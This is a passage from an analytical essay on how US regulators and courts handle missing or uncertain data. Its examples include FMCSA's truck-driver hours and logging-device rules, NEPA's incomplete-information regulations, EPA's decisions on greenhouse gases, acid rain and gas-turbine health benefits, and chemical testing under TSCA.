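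Public Citizen, a consumer group, and other organisations challenged the 2003 rule. In *Public Citizen v. Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration* (2004), the federal appeals court in Washington vacated the entire rule because FMCSA had not considered how it would affect drivers' health, not because data were missing. The governing statute required the agency to ensure that driving a truck did not harm the driver's physical condition. The agency had considered whether tired drivers cause accidents, but not whether long hours might, for example, damage their backs or immune systems.

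Judge David Sentelle also criticised four other parts of the rule, and two of those criticisms centred on missing data. He said the court was not ruling finally on these points, since the agency might handle them differently next time. Such remarks, known as dicta, do not bind later courts, but these served as a warning to FMCSA about what would happen if it gave the same explanations again.

One of these criticisms concerned the extra hour of driving. FMCSA conceded that drivers' performance begins to decline after the eighth hour on duty, and that the effect increases "geometrically" in the tenth and eleventh. Yet its cost-benefit model left out the effect of time spent driving, because the agency did not have enough data on the size of that effect. In the model, a driver who had driven for ten hours was no more likely to crash than one who had rested for ten hours and just set off. FMCSA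 then used the model's results to justify the eleventh hour. Sentelle called this circular, and wrote that uncertainty about the size of the effect was "no justification for disregarding the effect entirely".

Leaving an effect out of a cost-benefit model amounts to estimating it at zero, and FMCSA's own evidence contradicted that estimate. Sentelle suggested that the agency could have extrapolated from crash data on drivers who worked shorter hours. It could also have calculated how dangerous the eleventh hour of driving would have to be to outweigh the rule's benefits. If that break-even level was far higher than any study suggested, the agency would have had a good defence.

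The rule might have survived such an analysis. It gave drivers two more hours off between shifts and stopped them from extending the working day with breaks. FMCSA said the shorter day made up for the extra driving, but it cited no particular study. It also failed to acknowledge that the rule let drivers work more hours per week. A driver could restart the weekly count by taking 34 hours off, and so work 77 hours in seven days, whereas the old rules had barred driving after 60 hours on duty.

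### Recorders that the agency had not tested

The other criticism concerned electronic recorders, which FMCSA had proposed in 2000 because many drivers falsified their paper logbooks. The agency dropped the proposal in 2003, saying that neither the costs nor the benefits were adequately known. There was no significant market for the devices, and the agency had not tested the very few that existed. It also worried that inspectors would have to learn several incompatible systems, and that drivers saw the recorders as an assault on their dignity and privacy.

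But in 1995 Congress had ordered a rulemaking "dealing with" driver fatigue, including "automated and tamper-proof recording devices". Sentelle read this as requiring FMCSA, at a minimum, to collect and analyse data on what recorders would cost and achieve. The cost estimates varied enormously, but the agency had to decide which was most plausible and "hazard a guess". He wrote that "regulation would be at an end if uncertainty alone were an excuse" for ignoring an instruction from Congress.

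Sentelle criticized FMCSA's treatment of the benefits more harshly. He reasoned that truckers had strong incentives to cheat on their logbooks, so recorders would plausibly make them obey the limits and make the roads safer. Federal rules had allowed companies to use recorders voluntarily for more than 15 years, so FMCSA could almost certainly have tested them. He concluded that the agency's lack of knowledge was "willful". Because it had looked only at the drawbacks, it could not know whether the benefits were greater.

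An agency that does not want to write a rule has a reason not to gather data, because a study can only make its position harder to defend. A firm has a similar reason not to test its product when unknown risks count as safe. The court's reasoning only partly limits this strategy, because the duty to study recorders came from a specific instruction from Congress, which has given no such instruction about most of the devices that might make trucks safer.

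### What happened when recorders became compulsory

Congress ended the argument in 2012 by requiring recorders for long-distance truckers, as Levinson notes in *'Data Driven' Review*. FMCSA issued the detailed rule, *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (2015), and nearly all large trucks needed a recorder by 18 December 2017. The agency now quantified the benefits, forecasting that the mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year.

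Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring*, tested whether these benefits appeared. They used four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes between January 2017 and September 2018, according to the University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*. Many large trucking companies had installed recorders years earlier, so the mandate changed little for them. The researchers compared eight of these companies, as a control group, with smaller firms, which were more likely to have waited for the deadline. If the small firms' records changed after the deadline and the large firms' did not, the mandate was probably the cause.

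Compliance with the hours limits improved after the mandate. Firms with a single truck had 43% fewer violations. *Has Technology Made Highways Any Safer?* (2019), the researchers' article for EHS Today, reports that the most serious violations fell by roughly 36% soon after the deadline, and by more than 50% once FMCSA enforced the mandate strictly.

Crashes at small firms did not fall relative to those at large firms, and may have risen. The trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking reported an increase of 9% for firms with two to 20 trucks. Single-truck firms also had 26% more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely. The researchers attribute this to drivers trying to cover the same distance in less time once they could no longer stretch their hours. Earlier research had linked fatal crashes much more strongly to unsafe driving than to fatigue, so the additional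 unsafe driving could have cancelled out the benefit of more rest.

The evidence on crashes is weaker than the evidence on compliance. The data end less than nine months after the deadline, and eight large companies may not accurately show what would have happened to thousands of small ones. In their earlier working paper, *Did the Electronic Logging Device Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2019) said only that accidents may have increased. But Elking (2022) separately studied road deaths before and after the mandate and also found that it had not reduced them.

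Sentelle was therefore right that recorders would make drivers obey the hours limits, but his inference that this would make roads safer looks doubtful. This does not justify FMCSA's decision in 2003, because the agency had not predicted that drivers would speed, and the court had asked it to study recorders, not to require them. Still, a study might easily have missed the problem. The companies already using recorders were mostly large ones whose drivers seldom broke the hours limits, so a trial among them would have provided little evidence about owner-drivers rushing to finish within those limits. A useful trial would have had to include small firms and measure speeding and crashes as well as hours. FMCSA's later forecast of 1,844 fewer crashes also shows that a precise estimate can be less accurate than an admission that the effect is unknown.

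### No general duty to commission studies

The Supreme Court has since made clear that agencies do not have to fill every gap in their data. *Federal Communications Commission v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021) concerned limits on how many newspapers and broadcast stations one company may own in the same area. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must review these limits every four years and repeal or modify any that no longer serve the public interest. In 2017 it repealed two and loosened a third because cable television and the internet had given people many other sources of news. It also predicted that the changes would probably not reduce the number of stations owned by women and minorities.

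The FCC had little evidence for that prediction. It had counts of minority-owned outlets from before and after it relaxed similar limits in the 1990s, which showed a small fall followed by a rise. It had no data on ownership by women. An appeals court in Philadelphia told it to establish the likely effect through new research or an in-depth theoretical analysis.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the general statute on agency procedure imposes "no general obligation" on agencies to conduct or commission their own empirical studies, and that imperfect data are normal in government. The FCC had admitted the gaps in its data and repeatedly asked the public for better evidence. It had also considered two studies that a campaign group submitted and explained why it read them differently. The Court found the FCC's prediction reasonable on that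 record.

*Prometheus* makes it harder to read a general duty to investigate into Sentelle's remarks, but it leaves much of his reasoning intact. Congress had told FMCSA to deal with recorders, while no statute required the FCC to study who owns stations. The criticism of the cost-benefit model also did not depend on new research, since FMCSA already had studies showing that long hours at the wheel are dangerous and still put the effect at zero. The FCC, by contrast, based its prediction on the little evidence it had.

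The ruling makes sense for agencies with many decisions to make and little money for research. If a court could demand another study whenever the data were poor, opponents could delay almost any change. The FCC had already spent 17 years trying to loosen these limits. But asking the public for evidence works only if somebody outside the agency has it and wants to share it. Evidence about a hazardous product is often in the manufacturer's private files, as it was with MCHM. An agency that asks for data, receives none and treats the lack of data as evidence of safety has in effect put the burden of proof on the people who might be harmed.

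### Missing information in environmental reviews

Under *State Farm* and *Prometheus*, agencies must work out case by case how hard they have to look for data. For almost half a century, American environmental law had a written rule on the subject. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to prepare a detailed statement before major actions that significantly affect the environment, such as building a dam. The statement must describe the likely effects, but the agency may then go ahead even if the project is harmful.

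In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, issued regulations on gaps in this information. An agency had to obtain missing facts if they were essential to a reasoned choice among alternatives and the cost of finding them was not "exorbitant". If the cost was exorbitant or nobody knew how to find them, the agency had to weigh the need for the project against the possible harm. If it then decided to proceed, it had to include a worst-case analysis and indicate how probable the worst case was.

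In *Don't Gut Worst Case Analysis*, the lawyer Nicholas Yost (1983) defended the worst-case requirement as a simple rule for rare but important cases, in which an agency wants to do something that may cause severe damage and does not know what the effects will be. The requirement made officials think about disasters that were unlikely but conceivable. The Council proposed limiting it to worst cases above some minimum probability, but withdrew the idea after critics objected that this would weaken the analysis of unlikely catastrophes. It then dropped the requirement altogether, explaining in the Federal Register (1986) that it could "breed endless hypothesis and speculation".

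The 1986 version kept the duty to obtain essential information at a cost that was not exorbitant. An agency that could not obtain it had to take four steps:

1. state that the information was missing;
2. explain why it mattered;
3. summarise the credible scientific evidence, including responsible opposing views;
4. evaluate the likely effects using methods that scientists generally accept.

Agencies still had to consider unlikely catastrophes if the analysis rested on credible scientific evidence rather than "pure conjecture". They no longer had to state a probability, although the Council encouraged them to give one when they had reliable figures.

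The Council's concern about speculation was reasonable, because someone can always imagine a worse worst case, and an alarming scenario is of little use to a decision-maker who does not know how likely it is. But under the Council's own solution, an agency's evaluation may be thinnest on the risks it knows least about, because a risk that nobody has studied may have little credible evidence behind it. The Council reduced this problem by accepting theoretical approaches as well as data. It also confirmed that missing information itself triggered the duty, so an agency could not avoid the four steps by pointing to a lack of science.

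The Council said that agencies should judge the cost of research, including delay, in light of their overall programme needs, but did not require them to weigh it against the severity of the possible harm. This is a less noticed flaw, and it means the rule will require too much research on small harms and too little on large ones. A $5 million study is a poor use of money if the worst outcome is $1 million of damage, but a very good one if it might prevent a $5 billion disaster.

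One appeals court continued to demand worst-case analyses after 1986, reasoning that the statute itself required them. Masterman (1989), in *Worst Case Analysis*, described the dispute as it reached the Supreme Court, which ruled later that year that the statute did not require them.

### After 2023

Congress amended the statute in 2023, adding a narrower rule on missing information. An agency deciding how thoroughly to review a project may now use any reliable data source. It does not have to do new research unless the research is essential to a reasoned choice among alternatives and its cost and time frame are "not unreasonable". This rule applies only to choosing the level of review, whereas the Council's regulation applied to the full statement.

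Congress also required agencies to prepare an environmental assessment when nobody knows whether a project's effects will be significant, unless the project belongs to an exempt category. The assessment is a document of up to 75 pages, less extensive than a full impact statement. The agency uses it to explain either why the effects are not significant or why a full statement is necessary. The agency therefore does a limited investigation of an unknown effect instead of assuming that it is safe or dangerous.

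By January 2025 the Council's regulation required agencies to obtain essential information if the cost was "not unreasonable", according to the text reproduced in FindLaw's *Incomplete or unavailable information* (2025). That gave agencies an easier excuse than "exorbitant" cost had. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington concluded that the Council lacked authority to issue binding regulations, according to Venable's *CEQ Formally Rescinds Its NEPA Implementing Regulations* (2026). In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 1977 order under which the Council had issued them. The Council removed all its regulations that April and made the change final with its *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026).

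No regulation on missing information now binds the whole federal government. Each agency follows its own procedures, as the law firm Pillsbury notes, within the limits of the amended statute. The Council still offers a template and nonbinding guidance, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *CEQ Released New Guidance on NEPA Reviews* (2026). Agencies also have less time to gather missing information, because the 2023 amendments give them two years to complete a full statement and one year to complete an assessment. They may extend these deadlines only by as much time as they need to finish.

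Courts can still review whether an agency's reasons for not seeking information make sense, but they will defer to the agency more than before. In May 2025, the Supreme Court held in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that courts should give "substantial deference" to reasonable agency conclusions in environmental reviews. An agency that decides a study would cost too much or take too long, and explains why, now has a good chance of winning.

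## Air pollution: harms an agency called too uncertain

The Clean Air Act, as the leaded-petrol case showed, often requires EPA to act on incomplete evidence, but EPA has still cited uncertainty as a reason for not acting. Courts rejected that reason for greenhouse gases and accepted it for acid rain. In a January 2026 rule on gas turbines, EPA counted what companies would pay to comply but declined to put a money value on the deaths and illnesses that cleaner air would prevent, because it considered such figures too uncertain.

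### Greenhouse gases

In 2003 EPA refused a petition from private organisations to limit four greenhouse gases from new cars. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to set limits for any pollutant from new vehicles that, in its judgement, contributes to air pollution that may "reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". EPA said that the Act did not cover greenhouse gases and that, even if it did, regulating them would be unwise because scientists had not unequivocally established that the gases were warming the earth's surface. It also objected on policy grounds that limits on cars would be a piecemeal response and might make it harder for the president to persuade developing countries to cut their own emissions.

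The Supreme Court rejected these reasons by five votes to four in *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007). Justice Stevens, who had written the leading opinion in the benzene case 27 years earlier, wrote for the majority. According to the Court's official summary, EPA could avoid regulating only if it found that greenhouse gases do not contribute to climate change, or reasonably explained why it could not or would not decide whether they do. Uncertainty about "various features of climate change" did not justify avoiding regulation. If the uncertainty was "so profound that it precludes EPA from making a reasoned judgment", the agency had to say so.

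Under this test, an agency may have to act even when it is unsure about a great deal. EPA might know enough to conclude that warming endangers people in Massachusetts without knowing how fast the sea would rise there. The agency also weakened its case by not disputing before the Court that human emissions cause warming. Its policy reasons, such as the effect of car limits on diplomacy, had no bearing on whether car exhaust warms the planet.

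Justice Antonin Scalia replied in dissent that EPA had already said what the majority required, at length and with support from a 2001 report by the National Research Council. If he was right, the Court was asking for particular wording. But under *State Farm*, an agency that used that wording would still have to show why the evidence did not allow a judgement. The Court sent the petition back to EPA for a decision based on the statute, but did not order it to regulate.

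### Acid rain

EPA's limits on common air pollutants include secondary standards, which protect things other than human health, such as crops, wildlife and water. The secondary standards for sulphur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide dated from 1971 and protected plants from direct contact with the gases. They were not designed to address acid rain, the acidic compounds that form from these pollutants and fall on land and water. In 2012 EPA concluded that the standards did not adequately protect sensitive lakes and streams, but it kept them and set no new one. Environmental groups sued, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld EPA's decision in *Center for Biological Diversity v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2014).

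EPA had tried to design a new standard. This was difficult because the same amount of acid harms some waters much more than others. Limestone streams in Pennsylvania neutralise it, for example, while lakes in New York's Adirondack mountains are sensitive to it. EPA divided the country into 84 regions and devised a formula, the Aquatic Acidification Index, to connect the pollutants in a region's air with the expected harm to its water. The formula would have required deeper pollution cuts where the water was more sensitive.

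But EPA lacked much of the data for the formula. Between 20% and 60% of the acid reaches the ground dry rather than in rain or snow, and nobody had an efficient way to measure the dry part. The monitors for nitrogen oxides were not in places that represented sensitive waters. Field measurements of ammonia from farms were very limited, and EPA had few water samples from the western mountains, which have a number of sensitive lakes and streams. The agency therefore started a pilot programme to collect the missing data.

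The Act requires a secondary standard to be at the level "requisite to protect the public welfare", which means neither stricter nor weaker than necessary. Judge Raymond Randolph reasoned that if EPA could not tell whether a new standard met that description, issuing it would have been arbitrary. The environmental groups answered that EPA was leaving in place a standard it knew to be inadequate. Randolph replied that EPA had also identified the gaps in its data and begun a programme to fill them. He thought the Act's preference for prevention had limits, since "at some point, action infected by enough uncertainty cannot be called reasoned". He did not hold that EPA could find its standards inadequate and then do nothing.

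This reasoning is less convincing about the old standards than about the new one. Keeping a limit also means choosing a level, and everyone agreed that this level was wrong. A stricter limit might have missed the right level too, but perhaps by less. Waiting was easier to defend because Congress had created a separate programme in 1990 to cut emissions from power plants. Average sulphur dioxide concentrations had fallen by 78% since 1980, at least partly because of that programme.

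The Act also requires EPA to review its standards at least every five years, so the delay was not supposed to be open-ended. But EPA did not set a new secondary limit on sulphur dioxide, meant to protect ecosystems from acid deposition, until December 2024, more than 12 years after it had put off the decision.

### Why the courts reached different results

EPA had not determined whether greenhouse gases endanger people, which was the question under the Act. It had answered the equivalent question about acid rain, since it knew that the existing standards allowed harm, but it did not know where to set a better standard.

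Choosing a limit usually takes more evidence than recognising a danger. Suppose the air contains 10 units of a pollutant, and scientists agree that the highest safe level is somewhere between 2 and 8. An agency that must say whether the pollutant endangers people can only answer yes. But an agency that must choose a limit neither stricter nor weaker than necessary cannot tell whether 2, 5 or 8 is correct, even though it knows that 8 would be better than 10. Requiring exactly the right level gives the agency a reason to keep a limit that is certainly too weak, whereas a statute that allowed provisional limits would let it start at 8.

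EPA also explained its decision better on acid rain than on greenhouse gases. It went through the acid-rain formula input by input, showed which data were missing, and related the gaps to the word "requisite". Its scientific advisers had also asked for a more rigorous evaluation of the models. On greenhouse gases, EPA had offered what the Supreme Court's summary calls a "laundry list of reasons not to regulate".

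The government promised further research on both acid rain and, in 2003, climate change, so that promise alone does not distinguish the cases. The acid-rain programme was designed to supply the specific numbers EPA needed to write a standard, but general research on a large subject can continue for decades without an agency ever having to say that it knows enough.

### The gas-turbine rule

Gas turbines generate electricity and drive the compressors on gas pipelines. They emit nitrogen oxides, which react in the air to form ozone and fine particles no more than 2.5 micrometres across (PM2.5). Ozone inflames the lungs and aggravates asthma. Fine particles cause more deaths than ozone, mostly among people with heart or lung disease.

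In late 2024, under President Biden, EPA proposed limits that would have required most new turbines in regular use to match the performance of selective catalytic reduction, which injects ammonia into the exhaust to turn nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. The Trump administration's final version, EPA's *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026), bases its limits on that technology only for large turbines that run at more than 45% of their capacity. The proposal would have cut nitrogen oxide emissions by 2,659 tons in 2032. EPA expected the final rule to cut them by 15 to 296 tons that year, compared with the standards in force since 2006, and thought it might increase them slightly in earlier years.

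EPA announced in its *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026) that it would stop putting a money value on the benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone until it was "confident enough in the modeling". It said its past figures had given the public "a false sense of precision" about the value of these benefits. It would still report the tons of pollution and describe the health effects in words. The analysis continued to give compliance costs in dollars.

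As a missing-data rule, this has the same weakness as EPA's plan for microplastics. The agency promised to investigate new methods and have them peer reviewed, but it set no deadline and did not say how much confidence would be enough.

### How the 2024 estimate worked

For the proposal, EPA had used a shortcut called benefit per ton. Analysts model the emissions of a whole industry and use studies of air pollution and health to estimate how many deaths and illnesses those emissions cause. They convert this harm into dollars and divide by the tons emitted. To value a new rule, they multiply the result by the tons of pollution it would prevent.

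Most of the money represents deaths, which economists value by what people pay to avoid small risks. If people will pay $10 on average to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, then 100,000 people will together pay $1 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this figure the value of a statistical life. The $1 million is only an example, and EPA uses a different figure.

EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2024) put the health benefits of the proposed limits at $27 million or $92 million a year, depending on which health studies it used. The two figures are separate estimates and don't bound the true value. EPA also counted harms from the limits. Some of the injected ammonia escapes and forms fine particles, and the equipment makes turbines slightly less efficient, which increases carbon dioxide emissions.

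The last column of this table shows what happens to the same proposal if the analysis leaves out every effect on health and climate:

| Millions of dollars a year | Lower estimate | Higher estimate | Compliance costs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits of less nitrogen oxide | 26.7 | 92.0 | Not valued |
| Harm from ammonia and carbon dioxide | −12.1 | −23.0 | Not valued |
| Compliance costs | −22.6 | −22.6 | −22.6 |
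| Net benefit | −8.0 | 46.4 | −22.6 |

In the first two columns, the proposal's value depends on which health studies are right. In the last column, it appears to lose $22.6 million a year whatever the studies found. Any limit that costs money would fail in the same way, because the calculation includes no benefits to offset the cost. As in the cost-benefit model for truck drivers' hours, leaving out the benefits has the same effect as valuing them at zero, though EPA never claimed that cleaner air is worth nothing.

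A break-even calculation makes better use of the uncertainty. The proposal is worth its cost if the net benefit to health and climate exceeds $22.6 million a year. That benefit is $14.6 million on the lower estimate and $69.0 million on the higher one. EPA did not know which estimate was more likely to be correct. But if these were the only two possibilities, the proposal would have a positive expected value as long as the higher one had at least a 15% chance of being right. Unlike the last column, this calculation gives officials a specific question to discuss, which is whether the higher estimate is at least that likely to be right.

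### A looser limit that counted as a saving

The omission also affects the final rule, part of which relaxed an existing limit. Large, highly efficient turbines that run at 45% of capacity or less may now emit 25 parts per million of nitrogen oxides instead of 15. EPA compared them with the less efficient turbines that companies might otherwise build, which cost less and emit about 9 parts per million but burn more fuel.

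Under EPA's lower assumption about how many companies would choose the efficient turbines, those built in a single year would save $14.3 million of fuel over 30 years and cost an extra $3.9 million to build. The net saving is $10.4 million at a 3% discount rate, which gives later savings less weight. The turbines would also emit an additional 47 tons of nitrogen oxides every year. EPA reported these emissions and acknowledged that they do harm, but it did not put a dollar value on that harm.

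These figures allow a rough break-even test. At the same 3% discount rate, 47 tons a year for 30 years is equivalent to about 920 tons emitted at once. Dividing $10.4 million by 920 tons gives a little over $11,000 a ton. If a ton of nitrogen oxides does less harm than that, the savings from the looser limit exceed the harm. The 2024 analysis implied harm of about $25,000 or $86,000 per ton emitted in 2032. At either value, the harm to public health from the looser limit exceeds what companies save on fuel.

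The looser limit also reduces carbon dioxide emissions, because less fuel is burned. At the values EPA used in 2024, this reduction could offset much of the harm, or all of it on the lower estimate. EPA did not need to settle whether it would, because its analysis presented the change purely as a saving.

### The case against the old figures

Some of EPA's complaints about its earlier method are fair. Nobody had calculated a benefit per ton for gas turbines, so in 2024 EPA used the figure for industrial boilers, partly because their chimneys are about as tall. EPA also could not know where companies would build the turbines, and a ton of pollution does more harm near a city than in a desert. In a comparison with full air-quality modelling, the benefit-per-ton method had come within 30% of the full results for fine particles in four test cases and within 60% in a fifth. It was less reliable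 for nitrogen oxides, the pollutant at issue here.

The choice of health studies made an even larger difference. The higher estimate of the annual benefits from reducing ozone was $49 million, more than eight times the lower estimate of $5.8 million. For fine particles, the higher estimate was only about twice the lower one. A single total of, say, $60 million would not have shown readers how much of it depended on a disagreement among epidemiologists about ozone.

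But EPA had published two estimates of the benefits rather than a single total, and had repeated the calculation with figures borrowed from power plants and from oil and gas facilities. The power-plant figures lowered the smaller estimate by 23% and raised the larger one by 11%. All of these results are imprecise, but none is close to zero. Even if the lowest were double the true value, the benefits would still be about $10 million a year.

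EPA's best argument for a much smaller value applies to places where the air is already clean. The agency sets national limits for fine particles and ozone that are supposed to protect public health with an adequate margin of safety. It now suggests that reductions below those limits may need separate treatment, because the effects of low concentrations are harder to establish. If pollution below the limits did no harm, a new turbine in a clean area might do hardly any damage, and the national average benefit per ton would greatly overstate the value of controlling its emissions.

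The economists Bryan Hubbell and Alan Krupnick answer this argument in Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*. They note that a national limit is a policy decision and does not mark the level below which harm stops. Expert panels have repeatedly found that the evidence supports a straight-line relationship between fine particles and deaths, with no safe threshold. Some recent studies suggest that each additional unit of pollution does more harm at low concentrations than at high ones.

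There is less evidence below about 8 micrograms per cubic metre, slightly under the 2024 limit of 9. But EPA used to address this by showing how much of a rule's benefit came from reductions at each level of pollution, so readers who distrusted the estimates for clean air could subtract that part. OSHA had much less evidence on low doses of benzene.

### Uncertain costs

Costs are uncertain too, but EPA estimated them anyway. It lacked the data to calculate what advanced combustion controls would cost on smaller turbines, so it used the cost of catalytic reduction as a proxy and said that the result was probably too high. It also did not know how many companies would buy the efficient turbines that the looser limit favours, so it assumed two to four every five years and reported a range. EPA could have estimated the health benefits the same way, with an imperfect proxy and a clear warning.

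Hubbell and Krupnick make a similar complaint about the whole analysis. They note that EPA gave cost uncertainties only a few lines and did not quantify them, although companies often find cheaper ways to comply than regulators predict. If uncertainty justified removing a number, EPA would have to remove many of the costs as well to be consistent, which would leave no analysis.

A commentator in The Regulatory Review's *Valuing the Benefits of Reducing Fine Particles* (2026) sympathised with the view that EPA had exaggerated these benefits, but wrote that the solution "cannot be to remove those benefits from the scale altogether".

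The turbine rule is small. EPA expected companies to build about 44 of the turbines it covers each year, and only three of those to face higher costs. The method matters more for larger rules, where reducing fine particles has often accounted for most of the measured benefits. When EPA limited mercury and other toxic pollutants from power plants in 2012, it estimated the cost at nearly $10 billion a year and the benefits of reducing those pollutants at $4 million to $6 million. The same equipment would also reduce fine particles, which EPA valued at $37 billion to $90 billion. The estimated benefits were therefore at least three times the costs, but if EPA had left out the fine particles, the costs would have been more than 1,000 times the benefits.

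EPA also complained that reductions in fine particles had accounted for most of the benefits of rules aimed at other pollutants. Hubbell and Krupnick reply that a death prevented as a side effect is worth as much as one prevented on purpose, and that an analysis should include all the important effects of a rule, good and bad. This seems right for deciding whether a rule makes people better off, but it doesn't settle whether EPA should reduce fine particles through a mercury rule if regulating them directly would be cheaper.

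### Federal guidance on missing values

Circular A-4 is the White House budget office's guidance to agencies on how to analyse rules. EPA's 2024 analysis used the 2023 version. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the budget office to bring back the previous version, from 2003, which EPA applied to the turbine rule.

The 2003 version of the circular does not support leaving out uncertain benefits. As Resources for the Future notes, it calls for estimates that "reflect the full probability distribution of potential consequences", with upper and lower bounds alongside a central figure where possible. If an agency cannot quantify an important benefit, the circular recommends a break-even analysis. EPA gave neither a range nor a break-even figure for the health effects of the turbine rule.

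Under the circular, therefore, an agency can already avoid false precision by publishing a wider range. EPA's complaint that it had given "point estimates instead of just ranges" would be a reason to publish ranges. An agency that considers even the range unreliable can use the break-even calculation instead.

### What a court might do

The closest precedent concerns fuel economy. NHTSA, the car-safety agency from the airbag case, also sets fuel-economy standards, and in 2006 it issued new ones for light trucks. Better fuel economy reduces carbon dioxide emissions, but NHTSA gave that benefit no value because estimates of it varied widely. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA* (2008), the federal appeals court in San Francisco found this arbitrary. The court accepted that the estimates varied, but wrote that the value of reducing carbon emissions was "certainly not zero". It also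 noted that NHTSA had assigned dollar values to other uncertain effects, such as crashes, noise and congestion.

The Environmental Defense Fund (2026) and three other environmental groups relied on this decision when they petitioned EPA to reconsider the turbine rule, arguing that EPA had likewise put "a thumb on the scale". They also cited a Clean Air Act provision that bars EPA from assigning a default value of zero to health benefits unless specific data support it. The groups acknowledged that this provision governs EPA's periodic reports on the effects of the Act and does not apply directly to turbine standards. Still, it shows that Congress had considered this problem and did not want missing data to be treated as zero benefit.

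The fuel-economy precedent may not apply to turbines. NHTSA used its cost-benefit analysis to decide how strict the standards should be, so giving carbon no value weakened them. EPA sets turbine limits by identifying the best control technology, taking cost into account, and does not have to compare that cost with the dollar value of health benefits. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) explains that EPA prepares the cost-benefit analysis because presidential orders require it, and courts do not enforce those orders. The appeals court in Washington held in 1973 that EPA need not produce a quantified cost-benefit analysis for standards of this kind. The firm therefore considers a court highly unlikely to require EPA to put health benefits in dollars.

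The Supreme Court came closer to such a requirement in *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), which concerned the mercury rule. It held that EPA had to consider cost before deciding that regulation was "appropriate and necessary", and Scalia wrote that no regulation is appropriate "if it does significantly more harm than good". An agency can hardly make that comparison if it ignores the benefits. But Scalia added that EPA need not assign a monetary value to every advantage and disadvantage. In 2025 the Washington appeals court also rejected a general duty to balance quantifiable costs and benefits under the Act's renewable-fuel programme.

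*Massachusetts v. EPA* does not settle the question either, since it concerned a judgement that the Clean Air Act required. But its test still poses a problem for EPA, which had valued the benefits of turbine controls only 14 months before it called such estimates too uncertain to use. The petition argues that EPA had identified no new scientific evidence since then, and that it did not mention its own peer-reviewed guidelines on how to present uncertain benefits. An agency may change its policy, but a court can ask it to explain why the facts behind the old policy no longer matter. EPA also made this change without inviting public comment beforehand.

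The groups have a better argument about ammonia, because it concerns how EPA chose the limits. When EPA rejected catalytic reduction for small and medium-sized turbines, it said the extra ammonia emissions helped to "tip the scale away" from the technology. It was therefore comparing the harm from ammonia with the harm from nitrogen oxides. Tons are a poor measure for that comparison, because a ton of ammonia does more damage than a ton of nitrogen oxides.

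According to the Environmental Defense Fund, the final rule would lead to 178 fewer tons of ammonia in 2032 than the proposal, but at least 2,363 more tons of nitrogen oxides. At the values in EPA's 2024 analysis, the reduction in ammonia would be worth about $20 million or $41 million that year, and the additional nitrogen oxides would do about $60 million or $204 million of harm. EPA also cited the cost of the equipment, which alone might have justified its decision. But EPA chose to weigh one pollutant against the other, which required a common measure of harm, and it had just stopped using its dollar estimates.

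## Chemicals and pesticides: statutes on missing data

In the air-pollution cases, EPA decided how to treat uncertainty and the courts reviewed its reasons. Laws on chemicals and pesticides leave less to the regulator, because several of them state what happens when nobody has tested a substance. Lawmakers have tried very different answers:

| Law | What happens when data are missing |
|---|---|
| US Toxic Substances Control Act (1976) | Companies may keep selling the chemical, and EPA needs evidence of possible risk or wide exposure before it can order tests |
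| 2016 amendments to that Act | EPA must restrict or prohibit a new chemical |
| US Food Quality Protection Act (1996) | EPA divides the acceptable dose of a pesticide by a further ten |
| EU chemicals regulation, known as REACH (2006) | Companies may not sell the chemical |

### Evidence of risk before tests

The Toxic Substances Control Act covers industrial chemicals but not pesticides, food or drugs. About 62,000 of these chemicals were already in commerce when EPA began its reviews in 1979, and companies could go on selling them without testing them. The Act set out how EPA could deal with one that it suspected:

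1. To restrict a chemical, EPA had to find that it "presents or will present" an unreasonable risk, and support that finding with substantial evidence.
2. If the evidence did not exist, EPA could make manufacturers run tests, but only by issuing a formal rule.
3. To issue the rule, EPA had to find that existing data were insufficient, that testing was necessary, and that the chemical "may present" an unreasonable risk. Large-scale production combined with substantial exposure could take the place of the finding about risk.
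4. To make either finding, EPA needed to know something about the chemical's toxicity or about who came into contact with it. Companies did not have to produce that information.

EPA therefore often needed the data it was trying to collect before it could find a possible risk and order tests, according to Mondaq's *What The 'New TSCA' Has Accomplished*, which defends the amended law.

The courts eased this circular requirement a little. In 1984 a committee of federal scientists recommended tests on 2-ethylhexanoic acid (EHA), a liquid that about 400 workers handled to make metal soaps and other industrial products. Animal studies suggested that EHA harmed the liver and caused fetal malformations. The manufacturers replied that workers wore gloves, and that EPA had to show that an unreasonable risk was more likely than not. In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. US Environmental Protection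 Agency* (1988), Chief Judge Patricia Wald required only a "more-than-theoretical basis" for suspecting an unreasonable risk. She also let EPA infer exposure from how companies made and used the chemical.

That was a much lighter burden than the one OSHA faced after the benzene decision. But EPA received the last EHA results four years after the committee's recommendation, and it had started with animal studies of EHA itself. It had much less evidence when nobody had studied a chemical.

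EPA seldom managed to order tests. *Chemical Regulation* (2005), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, found that EPA had issued rules requiring tests for 185 of the roughly 82,000 chemicals then on its list. Officials said that a rule could take 2 to 10 years. An earlier GAO audit, *Toxic Substances* (1991), found that EPA had received test results for only 22 chemicals in 15 years. EPA had assessed 13 of them and concluded that three were dangerous. The agency had picked these chemicals because it had some reason for concern, so the proportion found dangerous is a poor guide to the thousands it never tested.

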